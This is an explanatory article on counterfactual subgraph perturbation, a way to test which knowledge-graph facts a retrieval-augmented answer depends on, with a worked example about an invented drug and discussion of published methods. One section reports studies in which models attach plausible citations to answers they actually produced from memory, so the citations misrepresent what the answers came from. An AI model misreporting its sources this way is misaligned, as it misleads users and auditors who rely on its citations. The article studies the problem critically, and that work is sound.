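# Counterfactual Subgraph Perturbation: Finding Which Knowledge-Graph Facts a Retrieval-Augmented Answer Depends On

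## How knowledge-graph answers are produced and what "depends on" means

Counterfactual subgraph perturbation is a method for finding which knowledge-graph facts a language model's answer depended on. An experimenter removes or alters some of the facts, has the model answer the same question again, and measures how much the new answer differs from the original. If removing a fact changes the answer, the answer counts as having depended on it. The result is harder to interpret when the answer stays the same, and much of the method's theory concerns that case.

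The setting is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In a RAG system a search step runs before the language model answers. It finds material related to the question and places it in the prompt, so that the model can draw on that material as well as on whatever it retained from training. GraphRAG is RAG in which the material comes from a knowledge graph. (Microsoft's GraphRAG is one particular system that shares the name.)

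### From graph to answer

A knowledge graph stores facts as a network: entities are the nodes, and named relations between entities are the edges. One fact is a triple, written (entity, relation, entity). In the notation of *ProgRAG* (2025), which describes a question-answering system built on such graphs, the whole graph is the set

$$G = \{(e, r, e') \mid e, e' \in \mathcal{E},\ r \in \mathcal{R}\}$$

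where $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of entities and $\mathcal{R}$ the set of relations. Triples that share an entity join up into paths, and many questions need a path rather than a single fact.

Suppose the graph holds four triples connected with the question "In which city is the maker of Zelvorin based?", where Zelvorin is an invented drug.

- A: (Zelvorin, made by, Halvor Labs)
- B: (Halvor Labs, based in, Turku)
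- C: (Halvor Labs, head office in, Turku)
- D: (Zelvorin, treats, asthma)

No single triple answers the question. A gives the maker but no city, while B and C give a city but connect to the drug only through A.

*LSP-RAG* (2026) describes the usual two-step procedure. First, a retriever starts from the entities in the question and follows edges outward to select part of the knowledge graph, called the retrieved subgraph. The system then writes the subgraph's triples into the prompt, and the language model generates an answer from them. For Zelvorin, the prompt might contain the sentences "Halvor Labs makes Zelvorin. Halvor Labs has its base in Turku. Halvor Labs has its head office in Turku. Zelvorin treats asthma," followed by the question. The model answers "Turku". This is the baseline answer because it comes from the unaltered subgraph.

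Zehtabi Sabeti Moghaddam, Dehghani and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Knowledge Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation (KG-RAG) with KG-SMILE*, write the same two steps as a product of probabilities. In simpler notation it reads:

$$P(a \mid q, G) \approx P_{\text{retrieve}}(S \mid q, G) \times P_{\text{generate}}(a \mid q, S)$$

Here $q$ is the question, $a$ the answer, $G$ the whole graph and $S$ the retrieved subgraph. The exact version sums this product over every subgraph the retriever might return, but in practice the system uses only one. Altering the retrieved subgraph and generating again tests the second factor, which is how the answer responds to the facts in the prompt. This does not explain why the retriever picked those facts.

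*KGRAG-Ex* (Balanos, Chasanis and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example of this process. It cut medical reference articles into chunks and prompted a language model to extract triples from each, which produced a graph of 53,411 nodes and 133,287 edges. One exam question asked how to classify the condition of a baby whose underdeveloped lungs (pulmonary hypoplasia) resulted from a shortage of amniotic fluid (oligohydramnios), which was caused by missing kidneys. The options were an association, a dysplasia, a sequence and a syndrome. The system identified the entities in the question and searched the graph for the shortest path between them. It found two triples linking pulmonary hypoplasia and oligohydramnios, each as a risk factor, to persistent pulmonary hypertension in the newborn. The system rewrote this path as a short prose passage and added it to the context, and the model chose "an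 association".

### What the retrieved facts and the citations leave open

The two triples in that medical path don't show whether the model's choice depended on either one. Retrieval determines what information the model is given, and often that is a lot. In *XGRAG*, Li, Bladinieres and colleagues (2026) asked a system what material Della's gift to Jim is made of in O. Henry's story "The Gift of the Magi". The retrieved subgraph had 21 nodes and 15 edges, and the system answered "Gold watch".

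Judging by eye which triples mattered is risky. *LSP-RAG* points out that a triple can look irrelevant in isolation and still connect an earlier reasoning step to the final answer, as Triple A does even though it contains no city. A triple that looks decisive may also have had no effect on the answer. *Ex-GraphRAG* (2026) lists one such failure, in which the language model makes no use of the graph material in its prompt. A model can also produce a correct answer from memory.

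A model's own list of sources may not match what produced its answer, because the list is also generated text and nothing forces the two to agree. LightRAG, the retrieval system that Li and colleagues built on, requests such a list in its standard prompt, asking for up to five of the most important references. The standard terms for this problem come from Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. They call a citation correct if the source supports the statement, and faithful if the model relied on the source in making it. A model that arrives at an answer and then attaches a plausible source is post-rationalizing, and they found that up to 57% of citations lacked faithfulness. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) had already made a similar distinction between sources that support a claim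 and sources that contributed to the output.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, showed that a small change to a passage can change which passage a model cites. Given five passages, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then copied four words of that answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon and ran the model again. The answer stayed the same, but the model cited the cartoon summary instead, although the Ledger article was still there. This happened for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims on three question sets built from Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a set built from web pages. The experiment shows that the choice of citation can follow surface wording, but not which passage the answer came from.

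That requires changing the fact itself. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, replaced a value, usually a date, with a false one in every retrieved passage and asked the question again. A model that repeated the original value must have produced it from memory. Across six models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims they could test came from memory. In the four models above 1.5 billion parameters, between 89% and 100% of these claims still carried a citation, about as often as claims taken from the passages. The cited passage could not have supported them, because the edit had removed the original value from all the passages. Automatic checkers that compare claims with sources did no better than chance at identifying these claims.

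The percentages deserve some caution. For one model, the share was 4.6% when the false date was two to five years off and 16.3% when it was more than a century off. All six models were small by current standards, and they read passages of text, not triples. Still, a citation to a triple is probably no more trustworthy than a citation to a paragraph, because the same kind of process produces both.

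### Dependence, necessity and sufficiency

Instead of asking the model which facts its answer depends on, we can intervene on those facts. This relies on the idea, which David Lewis argued for in 1973, that a cause is "something that makes a difference" to what happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) gives his definition for two distinct events $c$ and $e$ that both occurred: $e$ causally depends on $c$ if and only if $e$ would not have occurred had $c$ not occurred. Here $c$ is the presence of a fact in the prompt and $e$ is the model's giving a particular answer.

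Nobody can rerun history with one event missing, so Lewis needed an elaborate account of which imaginary world is closest to ours. An experimenter can do almost exactly this with a language model, by removing one triple and keeping the question, instructions and model the same. The model then produces the counterfactual answer. If the model samples its words at random, however, the answer may change even when the prompt does not. Lewis's later definition for chancy events fits that case better: $e$ depends on $c$ if the chance of $e$ would have been much lower without $c$.

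Since facts work in combination, the definitions have to cover sets. As before, $S$ is the retrieved subgraph; write $f(S)$ for the baseline answer.

- A set $N \subseteq S$ is necessary if removing it changes the answer: $f(S \setminus N) \neq f(S)$.
- A set $M \subseteq S$ is sufficient if it preserves the answer when everything else is gone: $f(M) = f(S)$.

Either kind is minimal if no smaller part of it would have the same effect. In this example, the invented model answers "Turku" exactly when the prompt contains A and at least one of B and C.

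| Triples removed | Triples left | Is the answer still "Turku"? |
|---|---|---|
| A | B, C, D | No |
| B | A, C, D | Yes |
| C | A, B, D | Yes |
| D | A, B, C | Yes |
| B and C | A, D | No |
| C and D | A, B | Yes |
| B and D | A, C | Yes |

The minimal necessary sets are {A} and {B, C}. The minimal sufficient sets are {A, B} and {A, C}. D is in none of these sets. The single removals in the first four rows identify only A, because B and C can each substitute for the other. Lewis's theory has trouble with the same structure, as when a second assassin would have fired if the first had not.

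The same experiments test both necessity and sufficiency, because a set of facts is necessary exactly when the facts left after removing it are not sufficient. If adding facts to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient, then a set is necessary exactly when it overlaps every minimal sufficient set. For example, if the minimal sufficient sets are {A, B} and {A, C}, then {A} is necessary because A is in both. {B, C} is also necessary because it shares B with the first and C with the second.

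Real prompts lack that guarantee, because an added fact can contradict the others or distract the model. *Rule-Based Explanations for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Systems* (Rorseth, Godfrey and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a stricter test. Its retention rule holds for a set of sources only if the output meets a chosen condition under every combination of sources that includes the set. An omission rule requires the same for every combination that leaves the set out. In the Zelvorin case, {A, B} passes the retention test because the answer stays "Turku" when C, D or both are added. Four triples give only 16 combinations, but the 36 nodes and edges in the question about Della's gift give up to about 69 billion. Rorseth and colleagues shorten the search by skipping combinations whose result follows from others.

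Researchers used both notions on knowledge graphs before anyone applied them to prompts. *Explainable Representations for Relation Prediction in Knowledge Graphs* (2023) gives a simple algorithm for each. One deletes a piece of evidence and checks whether the prediction changes, and the other keeps a single piece and checks whether the prediction stays the same. Applied to single triples in the Zelvorin case, the deletion test would return A and the keep-alone test would return nothing, which is a good reason to define both notions over sets. *Unifying Post-hoc Explanations of Knowledge Graph Completions* (2025) defines them this way for models that learn from a graph and predict its missing facts. Checking an explanation there means retraining the model, because the triples are training data, whereas in GraphRAG the triples are in the prompt and a check takes one more generation.

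### Relevance, truth and dependence

It is easy to confuse whether a retrieved fact is relevant to the question, whether it is true, and whether the answer depends on it. Triple B is relevant, but even if it is true, the answer does not depend on B alone. If Halvor Labs moved to Tampere last year and nobody updated the graph, then B and C are both false and the answer "Turku" is wrong, but it still depends on the pair {B, C}.

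Published examples involve wrong answers more often than one might expect. In the medical question, the baseline answer was "an association", but the right option is "a sequence", because the condition is known as Potter sequence. When Balanos and colleagues removed the node for persistent pulmonary hypertension, the model switched to the right option, but when they deleted the whole second triple, it kept the wrong one. "Gold watch" is also wrong, because Della's gift is a platinum chain for the watch. Li and colleagues found that removing the "Gold Watch" node changed the answer, which is sound evidence that the answer depended on that node but doesn't show that the answer was true.

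Relevance can be mistaken for dependence in a less obvious way. Li and colleagues tested their importance scores against labels that marked a component as important if its text resembled the baseline answer. This measures relevance, or something close to it. With the one-word answer "Turku", this rule would probably favour B and C over A, even though A is the only triple whose removal on its own changes the answer.

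Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, separately measure whether the answer is correct, whether its citations match the passages that human annotators marked as supporting evidence, and whether removing a document changes the output. On 7,405 questions, 53.5% of answers were correct, while citations scored 71.6%, so the right evidence often accompanied a wrong answer. They did not run the removals on the full set because of the cost. In the one case they worked through, a cited document had little influence on the output, while seven uncited ones shifted it. The count of seven partly reflects their threshold, which by design flags about half the documents as influential.

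### From removing words to removing graph components

Removal tests for RAG began with text. In *RAG-Ex*, Sudhi, Bhat and colleagues (2024) altered the model's input piece by piece and checked whether the answer changed. They tried six kinds of alteration, including random noise, synonyms and reordering. Of these, leaving out one token (a word or part of a word) at a time was best at finding the critical ones, according to the survey *Towards Trustworthy Retrieval Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (2025). Their explanations reached an F1 score, a combined measure of precision and recall, of 76.9% against end users' annotations. The score measures agreement with people about what looks important, which is not quite the same as what the answer depends on. RAGE, a system that Joel Rorseth and colleagues published in 2024, removed or reordered whole documents to find changes that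 would produce a different answer.

Graph-based versions followed within two years. In July 2025 Balanos and colleagues removed nodes, edges and sub-paths from a retrieved path instead of removing words. In September 2025 Zehtabi Sabeti Moghaddam and colleagues added random removals of triples, singly or in groups, and fitted a simple linear formula, called a surrogate model, to the results to estimate how much each component contributes. In April 2026 Li and colleagues merged duplicate entities before removing anything, and systematically compared the resulting scores with those of RAG-Ex.

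## Choosing which parts of the graph to remove or change

In the Zelvorin example, deleting only the "based in" edge between Halvor Labs and Turku leaves the answer unchanged, and so does deleting only the "head office in" edge. Deleting the Turku node removes both edges and changes the answer. The model and the original subgraph are the same each time, so the result depends partly on whether the experimenter removes single edges or whole nodes.

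### Nodes, edges, triples and names

The retrieved subgraph consists of a set of nodes $V$ and a set of edges $E$, where an edge $(u, r, w)$ joins entity $u$ to entity $w by relation $r$. The formulas for altering nodes, edges and names come from Li and colleagues, with small changes in notation.

Node removal deletes an entity $v$ and every edge attached to it:

$$V' = V \setminus \{v\}, \qquad E' = E \setminus \{(u, r, w) \in E : u = v \text{ or } w = v\}$$

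It tests whether the answer depends on the entity together with everything the subgraph records about it.

Edge removal deletes one edge $e$ and keeps both of its endpoints:

$$V' = V, \qquad E' = E \setminus \{e\}$$

Removing only an edge tests whether the answer depends on the stated relation when both entities remain visible to the model. Those entities can affect the answer if the prompt lists or describes them separately from their relations. For example, deleting edges B and C could still leave "Turku" as the only city in the prompt, and a real model might well answer with it. RAG systems also often supply text passages alongside the graph, and a passage could restate the deleted relation. Li and colleagues left these passages out because they can repeat or contradict the graph.

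Triple removal deletes one or more whole facts from the subgraph $S$:

$$S' = S \setminus \{T_1, T_2, \ldots, T_n\}$$

Removing a triple removes an entity from the prompt only if no remaining triple mentions it. Deleting A leaves Zelvorin in the prompt because D still mentions it, whereas deleting D removes asthma altogether. Removing a single triple tests whether the answer depends on that fact. Zehtabi Sabeti Moghaddam and colleagues, who remove triples at random, tried between 10 and 120 removals and settled on 20 as the best balance of accuracy and computation. Removing consecutive triples along a path, called sub-path removal, tests whether the answer depends on that part of the reasoning. Balanos and colleagues typically remove sub-paths of one triple, so their sub-path removal is nearly the same as triple removal.

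Synonym injection changes the name of an entity $v$ and keeps every fact about it:

$$V' = (V \setminus \{v\}) \cup \{v'\}, \qquad E' = \{(\phi(u), r, \phi(w)) : (u, r, w) \in E\}$$

Here $v'$ is the renamed entity, and $\phi$ maps $v$ to $v'$ and every other entity to itself. The test is whether the answer depends on wording. Turku's Swedish name is Åbo, so if the experimenter writes "Åbo" throughout, the model should answer "Åbo". That is the same city, but a score that compares the text of the two answers may still register a change. (Replacing a value with a false one is a different test, which can show whether the model took the value from the prompt or from memory.)

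In the Zelvorin example, removing an edge gives the same result as removing its triple, so only A changes the answer. The other alterations turn out as follows:

| Alteration | Triples lost | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Remove node Turku | B, C | No longer "Turku" |
| Remove node Halvor Labs | A, B, C | No longer "Turku" |
| Remove node Zelvorin | A, D | No longer "Turku" |
| Remove node asthma | D | "Turku" |
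| Rename Turku as Åbo | None | "Åbo" |

Node removal detects the dependence on B and C because both facts end at the same entity. But this grouping can also mislead, because removing Zelvorin deletes both A and D, and the changed answer doesn't show that D, the fact about asthma, was irrelevant.

The formulas also assume a clean deletion, but a system may leave parts behind. When Balanos and colleagues removed the node for persistent pulmonary hypertension from their medical path, they kept the two relations attached to it. One line of the altered path ended in "is risk factor for", and the other began with "has risk factor". The formula above would have removed both triples. When they removed the second edge instead, they deleted its label but left the two entity names side by side, so a reader could still see that the path connected them.

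Removing the edge switched the model to the right option, as removing the node had. Deleting the whole second triple did not, even though that removes the same relation and one of its entities. One question isn't enough to explain why, but broken text may have affected the model more than the missing fact did.

A related problem arises with graph neural networks, which take a graph itself as input instead of a description of it in words. *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (2021) blanks out a node by setting its features to zero, because deleting it would also change the structure of the surrounding graph. The nearest equivalent in a prompt would be a placeholder such as "an unnamed city", which keeps the sentences grammatical but reveals that there is a city.

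### Merging duplicate entities first

Node removal works only if each entity has one node. If the extraction step had written "Turku" in triple B and "City of Turku" in triple C, removing the node Turku would delete only B, and the model could still answer from C. LightRAG, which Li and colleagues' method is built on, merges entities only when their names are identical, so "Dr. Watson" and "Watson" stay separate.

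Duplicates also harm retrieval, because a path breaks wherever one triple ends in a name and the next begins with a variant of it. *Less is More* (2025), a paper on cleaning up knowledge graphs for RAG, proves that graph-based retrieval without merging duplicates is no better than ordinary retrieval if the two systems are otherwise the same, because the retriever is then just picking out unconnected triples.

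Li and colleagues merge duplicates in the retrieved subgraph before they generate the baseline answer:

1. They compute an embedding of each entity's name. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a piece of text, arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
2. They link two entities if both have the same type, such as person or place, and the cosine similarity of their embeddings is at least 0.7. Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and lower as they diverge.
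3. They collect linked entities into clusters. Any two entities joined by a chain of links go into the same cluster, even if their own names are not similar.
4. In each cluster they keep the entity with the most edges in the retrieved subgraph as its representative.
5. They reattach every edge to the representatives, delete edges that now join an entity to itself, and combine the entities' descriptions.

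In the story of Della's gift, this is meant to turn "Gold Watch", "Watch" and "The Watch" into one node.

To test merging, they ran node removal with and without it on "Goldilocks and the Three Bears". They labeled nodes by their resemblance to the baseline answer, and F1 against those labels was 0.71 with merging and 0.41 without. It makes sense that merging helped. If three nodes all stand for the watch, all three resemble the answer "Gold watch", but removing any one of them may change nothing. The size of the improvement is less certain, because merging also changes the list of nodes and therefore the labels, so the two scores are not fully comparable.

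The cut-off of 0.7 has weaker support. Li and colleagues varied the cut-off from 0 to 1 on the same story. F1 was about 0.828 for cut-offs up to 0.3, dropped as low as 0.694 between 0.45 and 0.6, and rose to 0.794 from 0.65 upwards. They chose 0.7 because it gave the best rankings of components, although not the best F1.

The high F1 at the bottom of the range is suspicious. A cut-off near zero merges almost every pair of entities of the same type, so the three bears and anyone else classed as a character would become a single node. An explanation of that graph would be nearly useless. F1 probably stays high because a graph with very few nodes has few places where it can differ from the labels. A cut-off near 1 merges almost nothing, so F1 should fall towards the 0.41 of the version without merging, but Li and colleagues don't describe a fall. Their 0.794 also differs from the 0.71 they report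 elsewhere for the same story, model and cut-off. These figures don't establish how much merging helps, or that 0.7 would suit another graph.

Wrong merges can also introduce errors. Suppose the graph also contains Halvor Foods, a company in Oslo. Its name resembles "Halvor Labs" and it has the same type, so the procedure might merge the two. The prompt would then place the maker of Zelvorin in both Turku and Oslo, and the model might answer "Oslo". A triple recording that Halvor Foods owns Halvor Labs would disappear, because both its ends would now be the same node. Clustering by chains makes wrong merges more likely, since one ambiguous name can join two groups that have little in common. Because the baseline answer comes from the merged subgraph, the method would then explain an answer that the original system might never have given.

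### Comparing the alterations

Li and colleagues compared three of their alterations on the Goldilocks story with one model, llava-7b. Node removal reached an F1 of 0.71, edge removal 0.32 and synonym injection 0.23. They conclude that node removal is the most effective at finding critical components and attribute this to the amount of information it deletes.

Node removal's advantage falls from 0.39 to 0.10 when the scores are averaged over all their stories and question types, with node removal at 0.62 and edge removal at 0.52. Llava-7b also scored highest of the five models they tried with node removal on this story, and the lowest scored 0.44. The labels may favour nodes as well, because a node's short name can match a short answer more closely than an edge that names two entities and a relation.

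A model that handles synonyms correctly should give an answer with the same meaning after an important entity is renamed, so the low score for synonym injection is not really a failure. A large effect would be a reason to distrust how the model interprets the graph.

Balanos and colleagues compared nodes, edges and sub-paths differently, by counting how often the answer changed on two sets of multiple-choice questions. MedMCQA comes from medical entrance exams, and MMLU covers many subjects, including medicine.

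| Question set | Stated total | Node removal | Edge removal | Sub-path removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 128 | 41 | 30 | 57 |
| MMLU | 37 | 6 | 8 | 23 |

The first row probably doesn't mean that node removal changed the answer in 41 of 128 attempts, or 32%. The three counts in each row add up exactly to the total, so if the total were the number of attempted removals, every attempt would have changed an answer. That seems inconsistent with the medical example, where deleting a triple changed nothing.

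The counts are more likely to be shares. Balanos and colleagues write that they compared how often each type of removal changed the output for each example, to find the most influential type. The 41 may therefore be the number of examples in which node removal had the most influence, or it could be the number of changed answers that came from node removals. The paper's wording fits both readings. Neither gives a rate, because there is no count of attempted removals by type. The number of possible removals also differs by type, since a path of $n$ triples has $n + 1$ nodes but only $n$ edges and $n$ triples.

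Sub-path removal has the largest share on both MedMCQA (45%) and MMLU (62%). Balanos and colleagues expected this, because removing a sub-path alters more of the path than removing a node or an edge.

### Why larger removals score higher

The larger a randomly chosen set of facts is, the more likely it is to contain a necessary set, meaning one whose removal changes the answer. Removing the larger set will then normally change the answer too, unless the extra removals happen to restore the original answer, for instance by deleting a fact that contradicted it.

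In the Zelvorin subgraph, for example, removing one of the four triples at random changes the answer 25% of the time, because only A is necessary on its own. Removing two at random changes it 67% of the time, because four of the six possible pairs change the answer: the three that include A, and {B, C}. Removing any three always changes it.

This complicates comparisons between nodes and edges, and between one node and another. In the subgraph for Della's gift, 21 nodes share 15 edges, so the average node has 1.4 edges. Della, the main character, probably has many more. Li and colleagues gave the node "Della" the highest importance score, ahead of "Gold Watch", and removing it led to a fabricated answer. Della may well be essential to the question, but the score may also be high because removing her node removed the most information.

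The same problem affects a result that Li and colleagues offer as validation. They compared each node's importance score with its number of edges, and most of the statistically significant correlations were strong. But removing a node deletes all its edges, so such a correlation would appear even if every edge mattered equally. Balanos and colleagues removed nodes from a single path, where a node touches at most two triples however many edges it has in the full graph. They found that influence did not rise steadily with the number of edges, and that the influential nodes tended to be either the best connected or the least connected on the path. Even this pattern may be an artefact of short paths, because at least two of the nodes in a three-node path will usually be one or the other.

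The standard correction is to compare each removal with random removals of the same size. *MEGAN* (2022), which presents a graph neural network that produces its own explanations, uses this correction for predictions on a numerical scale. Adapted to GraphRAG, it reads:

$$\text{Excess}(X) = d(X) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} d(R_j), \qquad |R_j| = |X|$$

Here $X$ is the set of triples removed, $d(X)$ is the resulting change in the answer, and $R_1, \ldots, R_m$ are random sets with as many triples as $X$. *MEGAN* uses ten random sets for each explanation. If $d$ is 1 for a changed answer and 0 for an unchanged one, averaging over all possible sets in the Zelvorin example gives these values:

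| Removal | Triples lost | $d(X)$ | Average for random sets | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge A | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Node Turku | 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Node Halvor Labs | 3 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Edge D | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |

An excess of zero means that deleting any three of these four triples would have had the same effect. The test therefore provides no information specific to Halvor Labs, and the answer may still depend on it. Real subgraphs are larger, and the averages for small removals will usually be much lower.

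Neither Li and colleagues nor Balanos and colleagues report a control of this kind. It need not take much computation, because nodes with the same number of edges can share one collection of random sets. Matching the number of triples doesn't make the two removals fully comparable, though, because a node's triples all concern one entity, while random triples are scattered across the subgraph.

Replacing triples instead of deleting them also holds size constant. Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, tested six models on 125 questions, with 50 triples in every prompt. The study kept the triples needed to reach the answer and replaced a growing share of the others with triples from an unrelated question. Even when about half the prompt was unrelated, average F1, which in this study measures word overlap with the correct answers, changed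 by only 0.003. Under a prompt that let the models use their own knowledge as well as the triples, replacing the whole subgraph with an unrelated one lowered average F1 from 0.627 to 0.231.

Canedo also found that varying the number of triples, from only the necessary ones up to 200, had no measurable effect. This suggests that large removals change answers mainly because they are more likely to include a needed fact, not because they shorten the prompt. However, Canedo's models included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the much smaller models in Li and colleagues' experiments may be more easily distracted. A stable average can also hide individual answers that improved or got worse.

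Which triples are deleted can matter more than how many. In *Evaluating Knowledge Graph Based Retrieval Augmented Generation Methods under Knowledge Incompleteness*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) deleted triples from the knowledge graph before retrieval. For one system, RoG, accuracy on a set of web questions fell from 76.75% with the full graph to 72.15% when they deleted a random 20% of all triples. It fell to 65.43% when they instead deleted one triple per question, chosen from a shortest path between the question's main entity and the answer. The targeted deletion lowered accuracy more than the random one for all three systems they tested and on both question sets, although the margin on the second set was sometimes under half a percentage point. Random deletion of 20% of triples can have little effect because it leaves a given two-triple path intact 64% of the time.

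Random sets can also do surprisingly well, which is the main reason to run the control. *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, compared explanation methods with randomly assigned importance scores, with the same proportion of the graph selected. Most methods beat the random scores, but DeepLIFT did worse on two of the datasets. In *The Compressive Knowledge Graph Hypothesis* (2026), Sourav, Baibakova and colleagues found something similar when they kept a few triples instead of removing them. They asked language models to propose solutions to 100 problems in battery science, each with a graph of 15 to 18 triples. A small set of top-ranked triples often led to nearly the same proposal as the full graph, but large enough random selections also recovered much of that proposal.

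## Generating the answer again after a removal

Once the experimenter has chosen what to remove, the rest of the test is a loop. Sudhi, Bhat and colleagues (2025), in *Towards End-to-End Model-Agnostic Explanations for RAG Systems*, divide it into four operations: split the input into parts, alter a part, run the system again and compare the outputs. Li and colleagues apply the same scheme to graphs. For single removal, which takes out one component at a time and keeps all the others, the procedure is:

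1. Retrieve the subgraph $S$ for the question, write the prompt and generate the baseline answer $a_0$. Store all three.
2. Remove one component $p$ from $S$.
3. Write the prompt again from $S \setminus \{p\}$, changing nothing else.
4. Generate the counterfactual answer $a_p$.
5. Measure how far $a_p$ is from $a_0$ and record the result as the importance score of $p$.
6. Restore $S$ and return to step 2 with the next component.

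Forgetting to restore the subgraph between removals would give wrong results. In the Zelvorin example, removing Triple B ("based in") leaves the answer at "Turku". If B stayed out while the experimenter removed Triple C ("head office in"), the answer would change, and the experimenter would attribute the change to C alone even though it takes both removals. Starting from the same subgraph each time also makes the runs independent, so they can happen in any order or all at once.

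### Before or after retrieval

The loop above alters the subgraph after the retriever has finished. An experimenter could instead delete the fact from the whole knowledge graph and let the retriever run again. With $R(q, G)$ for the subgraph that the retriever selects from graph $G$ for question $q$, and $f$ for the model's answer, the two counterfactual answers are:

$$a_p^{\text{subgraph}} = f\big(R(q, G) \setminus \{p\}\big), \qquad a_p^{\text{graph}} = f\big(R(q, G \setminus \{p\})\big)$$

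Deleting a triple from the retrieved subgraph can have a different effect from deleting it from the full graph, because in the second case the retriever may fetch a substitute. Suppose the full graph also contains a fifth triple, (Halvor Labs, manufactures, Zelvorin), which the retriever left out because it returns only four. Deleting Triple A ("made by") from the subgraph breaks the link between the drug and the company, so the answer changes. If the experimenter deletes A from the full graph, the retriever returns the fifth triple instead and the answer is still "Turku".

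Both results are correct. The model depended on A being in its prompt, but the system as a whole did not depend on A being in the graph. Auditing a particular answer requires the subgraph test, while deciding whether A can safely be deleted from the database requires the full-graph test.

Li and colleagues alter the retrieved subgraph and rerun only the generation step. Zehtabi Sabeti Moghaddam and colleagues remove triples from the knowledge graph itself, so their scores reflect the behaviour of both the retriever and the model.

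A changed answer after a full-graph deletion may only mean that the retriever missed a good substitute. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *What Breaks Knowledge Graph based RAG?*, built a benchmark from three graphs by deleting triples that directly answered a question and making sure that another route to each answer remained. For the question "Who is the brother of Justin Bieber?", for example, a graph might lack the triple naming Jaxon Bieber as his brother but still record that Jeremy Bieber is Justin's parent and that Jaxon is Jeremy's child.

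After the removal, the correct answers from all six tested systems were less likely to include the affected one. GPT-4o found 90% to 94% of the answers when given the alternative route and the logical rule connecting it to the answer, so the remaining facts were usually enough. In about seven in ten of the systems' failures, the retriever had not fetched any such route. In the rest, it had, but the model still answered wrongly. For example, when asked for Ian Holm's spouse, one system retrieved a triple naming Penelope Wilton but answered "Marriage".

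Explanations of retrieval and generation are clearer when the two are tested separately. Sudhi and colleagues test retrieval on its own by leaving out one word of a retrieved document at a time and recomputing how similar the document is to the question. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) explains the retriever's choice using the gradients of its neural network, which measure how sensitive the output is to each input. It explains the generated answer separately, with a method based on Shapley values, which average a part's effect over different combinations of the other parts.

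A third option is to edit the finished prompt, as RAG-Ex does when it deletes words. This tests whether the answer depends on the wording the model received. It is the easiest alteration to apply because it needs no access to the graph, but it can leave broken sentences. Deleting "Turku" from "Halvor Labs has its base in Turku" removes a fact and also breaks the sentence, and either change could affect the answer.

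### Keeping everything else the same

A difference between $a_0$ and $a_p$ is evidence about $p$ only if nothing else changed. The question, instructions and model version have to stay the same, but other things can change without the experimenter noticing.

RAG-Ex and RAGE both treat reordering the facts as a separate alteration, because order alone might change an answer. If a program lists triples by how well connected their entities are, deleting one edge could reshuffle the rest of the prompt, and the experimenter would be testing a removal and a reordering together. It is safer to fix the order when generating the baseline answer and delete triples from that list.

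Merging duplicate entities can cause a similar problem. Li and colleagues' procedure names each merged group after its best-connected member. If it ran again after every removal, deleting a single edge might turn "Gold Watch" into "Watch" throughout the prompt. They avoid this by merging once, before generating the baseline answer.

The more steps a system has, the more must be held fixed between runs. Zehtabi Sabeti Moghaddam and colleagues also tried a version of their system that rephrases the question in several ways, discards replies such as "I do not know" and combines the remaining answers. Generating new rephrasings on each run would make the answers vary for reasons unrelated to the graph. Discarding replies is a bigger problem, because a model should reply "I do not know" when a fact it needs is missing, so the filter would hide some of the effects that the removals are meant to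 reveal.

Then there is randomness in the model itself. A language model gives every possible next token a score $z_i$ and converts the scores to probabilities:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i / T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j / T}}$$

The setting $T$ is the temperature. As $T$ approaches 0, the highest-scoring token has nearly all the probability, and at $T = 0$ the system picks that token. At higher temperatures it samples a token, so the same prompt can produce different answers.

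Zehtabi Sabeti Moghaddam and colleagues compared temperatures of 0 and 1 on ten biomedical questions, using GPT-3.5-turbo. They marked in advance which nodes an explanation should highlight, then computed the AUC, which here is the chance that a marked node gets a higher score than an unmarked one. The AUC averaged 0.878 at temperature 0 and 0.744 at temperature 1. On some questions it was 1 at both temperatures, but on one it fell to 0.56 at temperature 1, barely above the 0.5 expected from random scores.

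Even at a low temperature, a small change to the graph can change the explanation substantially. Another test added one triple to the graph and measured the overlap between the old and new explanations, where 1 means identical. At temperature 0, the overlap was 1 in nine cases and 0.10 in the tenth. At temperature 1, it ranged from 0.70 to 1. Both sets average 0.91. The 0.10 may be reasonable, because the added triple supplied a new answer to one of the test questions. Running the unaltered prompt several times is a more direct check on randomness.

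### A controlled system is a different system

Li and colleagues made three changes to LightRAG so that any difference between answers would be easier to attribute to a removal.

- They shortened the instructions. The original prompt asks for headings, continuity with the conversation and a list of references. Their version drops all of these and tells the model not to vary its introductory sentence. Both versions tell the model to admit when it doesn't know and to use only the supplied information.
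- They set the temperature to 0, although the caption of the chart comparing temperatures gives 0.1.
- They supplied only the graph facts and left out the text passages that LightRAG would normally include.

Each change makes sense for the experiment. Without the first, for example, a removal that only altered the list of references would still count as a change in the answer. But the changes also make the system being explained slightly different from the one people use, and a fact can matter in one but not the other.

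Leaving out the passages probably makes the biggest difference. Suppose the normal system would also retrieve a passage that reads "Zelvorin, from the Turku firm Halvor Labs, is a treatment for asthma." That sentence answers the question without any triples, so removing A might not change the normal system's answer, even though the graph-only answer depends on A. When passages repeat the triples, graph-only tests tend to overstate how much the normal system depends on individual triples.

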